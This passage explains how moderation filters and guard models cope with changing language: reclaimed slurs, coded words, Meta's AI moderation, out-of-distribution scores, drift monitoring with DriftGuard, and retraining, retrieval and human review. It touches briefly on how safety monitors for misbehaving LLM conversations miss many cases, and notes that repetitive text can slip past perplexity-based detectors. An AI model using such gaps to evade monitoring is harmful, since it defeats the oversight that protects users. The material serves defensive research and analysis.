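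No system agreed closely with the community. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 for all the slurs together. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every score was negative, and the highest was 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than almost all of the systems.

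WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly all the derogatory ones. Its developers built it mainly to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation often gave reclaimed uses high scores for hate or harassment, but it gave many derogatory uses of the b-word hate scores close to zero.

Two of the systems show the difference between misapplying a policy and applying a disputed one. ShieldGemma's policy explicitly prohibits racial slurs. If the model flags a reclaimed slur, it may be applying the policy as written, and the objection is to the policy. LlamaGuard 3's policy prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed use does neither, yet the model flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates. On their reading, those flags are errors under the model's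 own policy.

When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 for recognizing reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability it gave for a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it may have separated the two slightly better. But Chance and Chang attribute the gain to the fall in probabilities for both kinds of post, which also makes the filter more likely to let real abuse through. Adding definitions to the prompt improved results for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but worsened them for Llama 3 and WildChat.

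Some of the disagreement arises because the systems lacked information that the annotators had. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the community, but the basic prompt for the models left this out. Without it, treating a slur as derogatory may be a reasonable guess. The annotators also sometimes disagreed with one another. The general-purpose models in the audit date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

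### How filters change the language they judge

The language in all these tests had changed or varied for reasons other than the filters, but filters also cause change. People who expect a platform to block or hide posts about killing or suicide may write "unalive" instead of the older words, whether or not the platform really blocks them.

This makes training text go out of date faster than ordinary language change would. Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful posts. The writers of a quarter of those posts then switch to a substitute, and the filter catches only 10% of the posts that contain it. Recall falls to

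$$0.75 \times 80\% + 0.25 \times 10\% = 62.5\%.$$

A test set collected before the switch would still give 80%.

Adding the substitute to a word list also blocks harmless posts. A person mourning a friend, a charity offering help and a teenager making a joke may all write "unalive" to avoid a filter. If the filter starts to block that word, they have a reason to invent another. The original word can also become weaker evidence of harm. If people with harmful intentions abandon it first, posts that still contain it will be harmless more often than such posts were in the training data.

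Blocking also affects later training data. If developers build the next corpus from publicly visible posts, it will contain few of the posts the previous filter removed, and the model will have fewer examples of the language it is supposed to catch.

Chance and Chang expect the problems they found with reclaimed slurs to extend to youth slang and platform-specific vocabulary, which can change faster than developers update their systems. A policy fixed in training and a definition in a prompt both stay the same until somebody revises them.

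### Meta's move to AI moderation

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years to enforce the rules on its apps. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026) reports that the company's earlier systems covered about 80 languages, while the new ones cover the languages of 98% of people online. Meta says the new systems can also interpret slang, emoji and code words that change quickly or differ by region. In early tests, a system for detecting adult sexual solicitation found more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

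Meta employees gave the *Guardian* a different account in November, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said that the AI systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. They also said that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected. Earlier in the year, according to The Decoder, an insider told the *Financial Times* that the models were removing or hiding harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

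Meta rejected the criticism. It told the *Guardian* that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations, and that users can appeal.

Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figure is an average. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language. An AI system gets 7.4% wrong in languages that make up 90% of the decisions, and 20% wrong in the others. Its overall error rate is

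$$0.9 \times 7.4\% + 0.1 \times 20\% \approx 8.7\%,$$

which is 13% lower than the human rate, although speakers of the less common languages now meet twice as many errors. These numbers are invented. Meta's statement gives no error rates by language, so its average neither confirms nor refutes what the employees said about languages other than English. Nor does covering a language mean judging it as accurately as English.

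The employees described failures they had seen at work, which shows that such failures happen but not how often. People who handle complaints hear mostly about wrong decisions. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Staff who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may judge the new systems harshly, just as Meta has reasons to publish its most favourable results.

Meta says that before deployment it compares its AI systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the models' training data included human reviewers' earlier decisions in appeal cases. If those reviewers tended to misread a dialect, as the workers in the 2019 study probably did, a model could learn the same tendency. A test that used similar reviewers as its standard would then count the model's misreadings as correct.

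## Detecting unfamiliar language and updating the filter

Developers cannot list in advance every word and sense that a filter will have to handle, but they can have a program measure how much each new text differs from the training data and send the most unusual texts to a person. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A program can also compare batches of recent text with older text to find out when the filter needs an update.

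### Three scores for a single text

The easiest score to obtain is the filter's highest class probability. If the filter gives a text a probability $p$ of being harmful, this score is $\max(p, 1-p)$. It is 0.5 when both labels are equally probable and close to 1 when one label is much more probable, so a low value suggests an unfamiliar text. The naive Bayes filter gave "Ask me about quillcoin" a 20% probability of being spam, so its highest class probability is 0.80. A developer who sent every message scoring below 0.90 to a reviewer would catch it.

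Perplexity is computed with a language model trained on the same kind of text as the filter, so it does not depend on the filter's decision. New strings and unfamiliar spellings raise it, but they can go unnoticed in a long text because perplexity averages over all tokens. Suppose a model gives one token of a new word a probability of 0.0001 and every other token 0.1. The new word raises perplexity from 10 to about 40 in a five-token message, but only to about 11.5 in a 50-token message.

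A distance score needs a vector for the whole text, such as the average of the vectors that a model computes for its tokens. The Mahalanobis distance $d$ compares this vector $z$ with the mean $\mu$ of the training texts:

$$d^2 = (z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the training vectors vary in each direction. If $z$ were a single number, $d$ would be its distance from the mean in standard deviations. Another option is to measure the distance to the nearest training examples.

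One would expect the scores to flag the following word situations:

| Word situation | Highest class probability | Perplexity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New word, no other clues ("Ask me about quillcoin") | Often | Yes | Possibly |
| New word, strong clues ("Claim your free quillcoin") | No, but the filter is right | Probably | Possibly |
| Dialect or topic missing from the training data | Only if the filter is unsure | Usually | Usually |
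| Old word, new sense, ordinary sentence ("Look at that gammon") | No | No | No |

A filter trained before "gammon" became an insult illustrates why the last row is so difficult. It might give "Look at that gammon" a 1% probability of being harmful, so the highest class probability is 0.99. The words are common, so perplexity is low, and the vector lies close to those of harmless training texts about food. If someone later writes the same sentence about a person, all three scores stay the same, because they depend only on the words and the trained models, and neither has changed. No detector that receives only this sentence can distinguish the two uses.

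Perplexity can reveal a new sense of an old word when the surrounding words are unusual for it. "An ice has been parked at the charger", where "ice" means a car with an internal combustion engine, may have a high perplexity because "ice" rarely appears with "parked". But in tests by Zheng and colleagues, new senses of old words had the lowest perplexity of any type of neologism.

Many insults are ordinary words that have gained a derogatory sense and kept their harmless ones. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled 19 such English words in *HALTT*, including "snowflake" and "ratchet". Emoji can work similarly. In its comment *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes a video celebrating the Holocaust, captioned "6 million" and a juice box emoji. The juice box stands for "Jews" because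 "juice" sounds similar. A filter that received only the caption would find little unusual in it.

### How well the scores work

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared two scores for detecting unfamiliar text, highest class probability and perplexity, using models that are small by current standards. They distinguished features that help determine a text's label from those that do not. In a film review, "best" helps determine whether the verdict is positive, while "movie" only reveals the topic. The table gives some of their results as AUC, the percent chance that a score ranks a random unfamiliar text as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50.

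| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Highest class probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 57.5 | 98.7 |
| Five largest categories of news | Other categories of news | 78.9 | 60.2 |
| Film reviews | Film reviews edited to reverse the label | 63.7 | 53.5 |
| Pairs of sentences | Pairs that differ by an antonym | 55.3 | 4.5 |

Perplexity worked better when mainly the topic or style changed, and highest class probability worked better when texts belonged to categories the classifier had never learned. Neither worked well on the edited reviews, in which a few changed words reversed the correct label. A new sense of a word is even harder to detect, because it can reverse the label without changing any words.

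The antonym pairs repeat most of their words, which made them more predictable than ordinary text, so perplexity ranked them as more familiar. Arora and colleagues warn that people could use repetition to get past a perplexity-based detector.

The filter can still label unfamiliar text correctly. Perplexity identified the business reviews almost perfectly, but the classifier trained on film reviews labelled 94.4% of them correctly, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews. Having people check all the business reviews would therefore have achieved very little.

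More recent comparisons also find that results depend heavily on the kind of text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tested several scores on a model trained to summarize BBC news. Mahalanobis distance, measured on the input, had an AUC of 98.6 for separating Reddit posts from BBC articles, but only 69.0 for separating CNN articles from them. Perplexity, measured on the model's output, had an AUC of 41.7 for the CNN articles, which is worse than guessing.

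Averaging the token vectors causes part of the difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens. The familiar texts have one token near $(1,1)$ and one near $(-1,-1)$, while the unfamiliar ones have tokens near $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Both kinds average to about $(0,0)$, so a distance between averages cannot separate them. Their method learns which tokens to give more weight, and it raised the AUC for CNN articles to 97.5. It was much less successful on English–French translation, where a threshold that passed 95% of familiar texts also passed about 70% of unfamiliar ones.

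Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether adding perplexity and Mahalanobis distance improves a guard model. They trained the guard on ordinary safe and unsafe chatbot conversations, then tested it on seven kinds of misbehaviour missing from the training data. With a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard alone caught an average of 31% of the bad conversations across the seven kinds. Adding the two scores raised this to 39%.

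The improvement came with more false positives. The guard model alone flagged none of the harmless conversations that the researchers had translated into Swahili, but with both scores added it flagged 97.8% of them. Mahalanobis distance caused most of these false positives. When the researchers used it without perplexity, 98.4% of the Swahili conversations were flagged. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the data that define a normal text reduced this to 7.6%. A platform that blocked unusual texts instead of having someone check them could therefore shut out speakers of a whole language until it supplied such examples.

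The choice of model also affects the distances. According to *Trust The Typical* (2026), training a model for a task can damage the arrangement of vectors that distance scores rely on. But in tests by Feng and colleagues, vectors from the trained guard worked better than those from a model without that training.

### Monitoring batches with DriftGuard

A small fall in recall may be visible only across thousands of texts. DriftGuard, by Xin and colleagues, therefore compares a recent batch of comments with a reference batch. It has seven monitors and updates the filter if any of them exceeds its threshold.

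One monitor breaks the comments into character n-grams, which are short runs of characters. The three-character runs in "gammon", for example, are "gam", "amm", "mmo" and "mon". If $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of n-gram $i$ in the old and new batches, and $M_i$ is the average of the two, the Jensen-Shannon distance is

$$JS(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}}.$$

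The measure is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no n-grams in common. New strings increase it, but it can't detect a new meaning from the word alone, since "gammon" contributes the same four n-grams whether it means meat or a person.

Another monitor tracks the filter's uncertainty through the average entropy of its decisions,

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

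which is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.14 at $p = 0.98$. Two monitors of toxic risk track the mean probability of toxicity and the share of comments that the filter flags. Two more track attacks on identity groups, using labels in the dataset. The missed-harm monitor measures false negatives as a share of all comments.

Xin and colleagues tried the system on the two shifts for which the unchanged filter had a recall of about 0.85 and 0.71. Bold type marks the values that triggered an update:

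| Monitor | Later Civil Comments | Jigsaw to DynaHate |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Share of identity attacks | **+0.033** | no labels |
| Mean identity-attack score | **+0.031** | no labels |
| Entropy | +0.007 | **+0.219** |
| Mean toxic probability | −0.001 | **+0.141** |
| Share of comments flagged | −0.001 | **+0.165** |
| Missed harm | **+0.012** | **+0.131** |

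The Jensen-Shannon distance stayed below its threshold of 0.30 in both cases, even on DynaHate, where the filter missed 29% of the toxic texts. Xin and colleagues conclude that monitoring overall change in the text is not enough.

In the table, the three monitors that triggered an update on Civil Comments all used human labels, while the four that need only the text and the filter's output did not trigger one. On a live platform, labels arrive only after somebody has reviewed the comments, so the system might not have detected the shift until then. Xin and colleagues suggest delayed reviews, disagreement between models or lists of high-risk words as substitutes, but their experiments used the datasets' own labels.

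### What the update changed

After a trigger, DriftGuard trains the filter on 800 recent labelled examples. The planned mix is 35% toxic texts that the filter is likely to miss, another 25% of the same kind that concern identity groups, 25% harmless texts that the filter is likely to flag, and 15% texts whose classification is uncertain. The training takes little compute because it changes only a small set of added parameters and the final classification layer.

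Recall rose from 0.8453 to 0.8777 on the later Civil Comments and from 0.7107 to 0.8523 on DynaHate. The paper does not report false positives, but they can be calculated by subtracting the false negatives from the total number of errors. The share of harmless comments that the filter flagged stayed at about 21% on Civil Comments but rose from 63% to 71% on DynaHate. Out of every 1,000 DynaHate texts, the number of toxic texts the filter missed fell from 159 to 81, while the number of harmless texts it flagged rose from 284 to 318.

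Some of the gain on DynaHate may come from a new threshold. Xin and colleagues set the updated filter's threshold on labelled DynaHate texts, aiming for a recall of 0.85, while the old filter kept the threshold chosen on Jigsaw. They did not test the old filter with a new threshold. Macro-F1 stayed at about 0.53, so the updated filter was not clearly better at separating hateful texts from non-hateful ones.

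Selecting the 800 examples may have helped a little. An update on randomly chosen examples, half toxic and half harmless, reached a recall of 0.8501 on Civil Comments and 0.8171 on DynaHate. However, the paper also reports that the filter missed fewer texts after this random update than after the update on DriftGuard's selection. A filter with lower recall must miss more texts on the same test set, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right.

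### False alarms and thresholds

The rule that any monitor can trigger an update makes false alarms more likely. If each of seven independent monitors has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a quiet period, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^7 \approx 30\%.$$

With weekly checks, that would mean about 16 unnecessary updates a year. Keeping the combined false alarm rate at 5% would require a rate of about 0.7% for each monitor, which would make the monitors slower to react to real changes. The monitors are not independent, because the filter usually flags more comments when its average toxic probability rises, so the true combined rate is probably between 5% and 30%. Both experiments involved a shift, and neither measured how often the system triggers without one.

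The missed-harm monitor triggers when false negatives, as a share of all comments, rise 0.5 percentage points above the reference value, which was about 6.5% on Civil Comments. Between two batches of 6,500 comments from an unchanged source, a rise that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

On a platform where only 1% of posts are harmful, the same threshold would be far too high. A filter with a recall of 0.80 would miss harmful posts equal to 0.2% of the traffic, and the monitor would not react until recall fell below 0.30. The monitor can also react when recall stays the same, because missed harm rises with the harmful share of posts. Xin and colleagues describe their thresholds as settings for these experiments, not as universal constants.

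### Repairing the filter

Once developers know about a gap, they have several ways to close it:

| Repair | Most useful for | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on recent text | Broad changes in vocabulary, topics and dialects | New labels, computation, loss of earlier abilities |
| Collecting examples that defeat the model | Weaknesses that people can find by trying | Trained writers, unrealistic or repetitive examples |
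| Retrieving definitions and examples | Specific new words, senses and policies | Keeping the library current, searching it for every text |
| Human review | Ambiguous posts that need context | Staff time, delay, reviewers' own mistakes |

Retraining can combine recent unlabelled text with labels or explanations. The unlabelled text can give "quillcoin" a useful vector, but the filter needs labels or an explanation to learn that posts promoting it are fraudulent.

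How often a model needs retraining depends on how fast its input changes. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), a classifier of Stack Exchange questions went 52 weeks without retraining, and its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Retraining it every 13 weeks kept its performance much steadier, and it clearly improved after each update. The toxicity filter in the Civil Comments test, by contrast, had lost almost no recall.

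Training a filter only on new material can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model gets worse at tasks it had already learned. Training again on everything avoids this but takes more computing, and developers then have to recheck the filter's performance on all the older kinds of harm. Mo and colleagues propose a system called RouteGuard, in which one model sends each conversation to specialist models for areas such as cybersecurity or physical harm. To cover a new threat, developers train one more specialist and adjust the model that assigns the conversations. This makes it easier to cover a threat once developers know about it, but does little to help the system recognize threats they don't know about. On unfamiliar sources, RouteGuard's largest version had an F1 score of 66.3, practically the same as the 66.1 of the best single guard model.

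### Collecting examples that defeat the model

Developers can ask people to find a model's weaknesses instead of waiting for new language to arrive. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) built DynaHate this way in *Learning from the Worst*. They began with a classifier trained on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets. Annotators wrote texts they expected it to misclassify and saw its decisions as they worked. The researchers then trained a new classifier on the results, and the annotators tried to fool that one. Four rounds produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

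From the second round on, half of the entries were copies of other texts with small edits that reversed the correct label. An annotator could replace the target of an insult with "the local council" so that it no longer attacked a protected group. Such pairs discourage a classifier from relying on single words. Accuracy on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences for hate speech detection, rose from 60% after the first round to 95% after the last.

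A high score on such sentences doesn't guarantee good results on real posts, as *HateDay* showed with random tweets. The collection process also created its own patterns. In the second round, some annotators wrote many sentences from the same template and changed only the group, which made the examples easy to learn, so Vidgen and colleagues banned templates. The classifier's performance also dropped substantially on texts by annotators whose work it had not seen in training, because it had partly learned how particular people write. The project needed 20 trained annotators, who had to spend their time writing and checking hateful text.

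### Looking up examples at decision time

Retrieval supplies information to the filter without retraining it. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system developed at Meta that does this. The system converts each incoming text into a vector, finds the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe examples in a library, and gives all four to a language model with the text. Developers can add an example to the library within minutes or hours, while retraining typically takes days or weeks.

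The language model scored a perfect 1 on its original test set, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. On prompts from another source, it scored 0.229 with the original library and 0.791 after the researchers added 1,691 labelled examples. The added examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts, so the result shows how well retrieval works once somebody has collected and labelled examples of the new material.

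For a new word, the library could contain a definition and a few sentences that use it. Usage examples help models with unfamiliar words in Korean and Chinese, and *NeoN* (2025) reports the same for 81 Polish neologisms from 2024. Models wrote better definitions of those words with three examples than with none, and better still with five. For an old word in a new sense, the entry should describe both senses. If the library contained only the insulting use of "gammon", the filter could flag recipes, and if it contained only recipes, the filter could mistake the insult for the food.

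### Sending uncertain cases to people

Human review helps only where reviewers are more likely to be right than the filter. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, start from a rule that expresses this. For a filter with two labels, the rule is to send a text $x$ to a person if

$$P(\text{reviewer is right} \mid x) \geq \max(p, 1-p).$$

The right-hand side is the highest class probability, provided that the filter's probabilities are accurate.

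As an example with invented numbers, take a platform with 100,000 posts a day, of which 4,200 are harmful. The filter flags posts that score above 0.5, and reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong:

| Filter's score | Posts | Harmful posts | Errors if the filter decides | Errors if people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 74,000 | 400 | 400 | 7,400 |
| 0.02 to 0.2 | 20,000 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
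| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3,000 | 900 | 900 | 300 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 150 |
| Above 0.8 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 100 | 150 |

If the filter classifies every post without human review, it makes 2,400 errors (1,800 false negatives and 600 false positives). Sending the 4,500 posts with scores between 0.2 and 0.8 to human reviewers reduces the total to 1,450 errors (1,090 false negatives and 360 false positives) and raises recall from 57% to 74%. At one minute per post, the reviews take 75 hours of work a day.

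Reviewing more posts would not necessarily help. If people also reviewed the 20,000 posts scored between 0.02 and 0.2, they would catch 450 more harmful posts but wrongly flag 1,950 harmless ones. The platform would make more errors overall and need more than five times as many reviewer hours per day. It might still choose this for a kind of harm so serious that missing one post is worse than wrongly blocking several.

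Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases judged correctly fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If the accuracy of the platform's reviewers fell similarly, from 90% to 79%, human review would prevent 455 errors a day instead of 950. Mou and colleagues designed a system that uses a reviewer's recent record to decide whether to send them the next case. It did better than a system that assumed constant accuracy, including on hate speech, but the reviewers in these tests were simulated. The system also needs someone to check the reviewers' decisions, and those checks may arrive late.

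### Gaps that nobody has noticed

All these fixes depend on someone or something noticing the unfamiliar usage. Updating the filter on recent posts helps it detect quillcoin fraud only if the people who label those posts recognize the fraud. Annotators trying to defeat a model use the tricks and code words they know, and a library contains only the senses that somebody has entered. In the example above, 900 harmful posts score below 0.2 and never reach a reviewer. An insult would be among them if the filter gave it a low score based on the word's old, harmless sense.

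Automated searches for new language reduce this dependence but don't remove it. Franzese and colleagues filtered more than 20,000 candidates down to 19 words, but all the candidates came from existing lists of offensive or abusive terms, so somebody had already recorded them.

In a broader search of Korean newspapers, Lee and colleagues used a program to extract 1,627,371 strings that were missing from a dictionary. After filtering and expert review, 1,269 of them, or about one in 1,280, counted as neologisms. Experts found another 516 by looking for phrases such as "a neologism called", which writers use only when they have already noticed that a word is new.

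A platform can also have people check a random sample of the posts that the filter passed, whatever their scores. Suppose 94,000 posts score below 0.2 each day, 50 of them contain a new coded insult, and reviewers check a random 500. The sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of the 50 on any given day, and about an 84% chance over a week. The reviewer still has to recognize the insult. Someone who sees "Look at that gammon" without the surrounding conversation could reasonably mark it as harmless, and that mistaken label could then enter the next training set.
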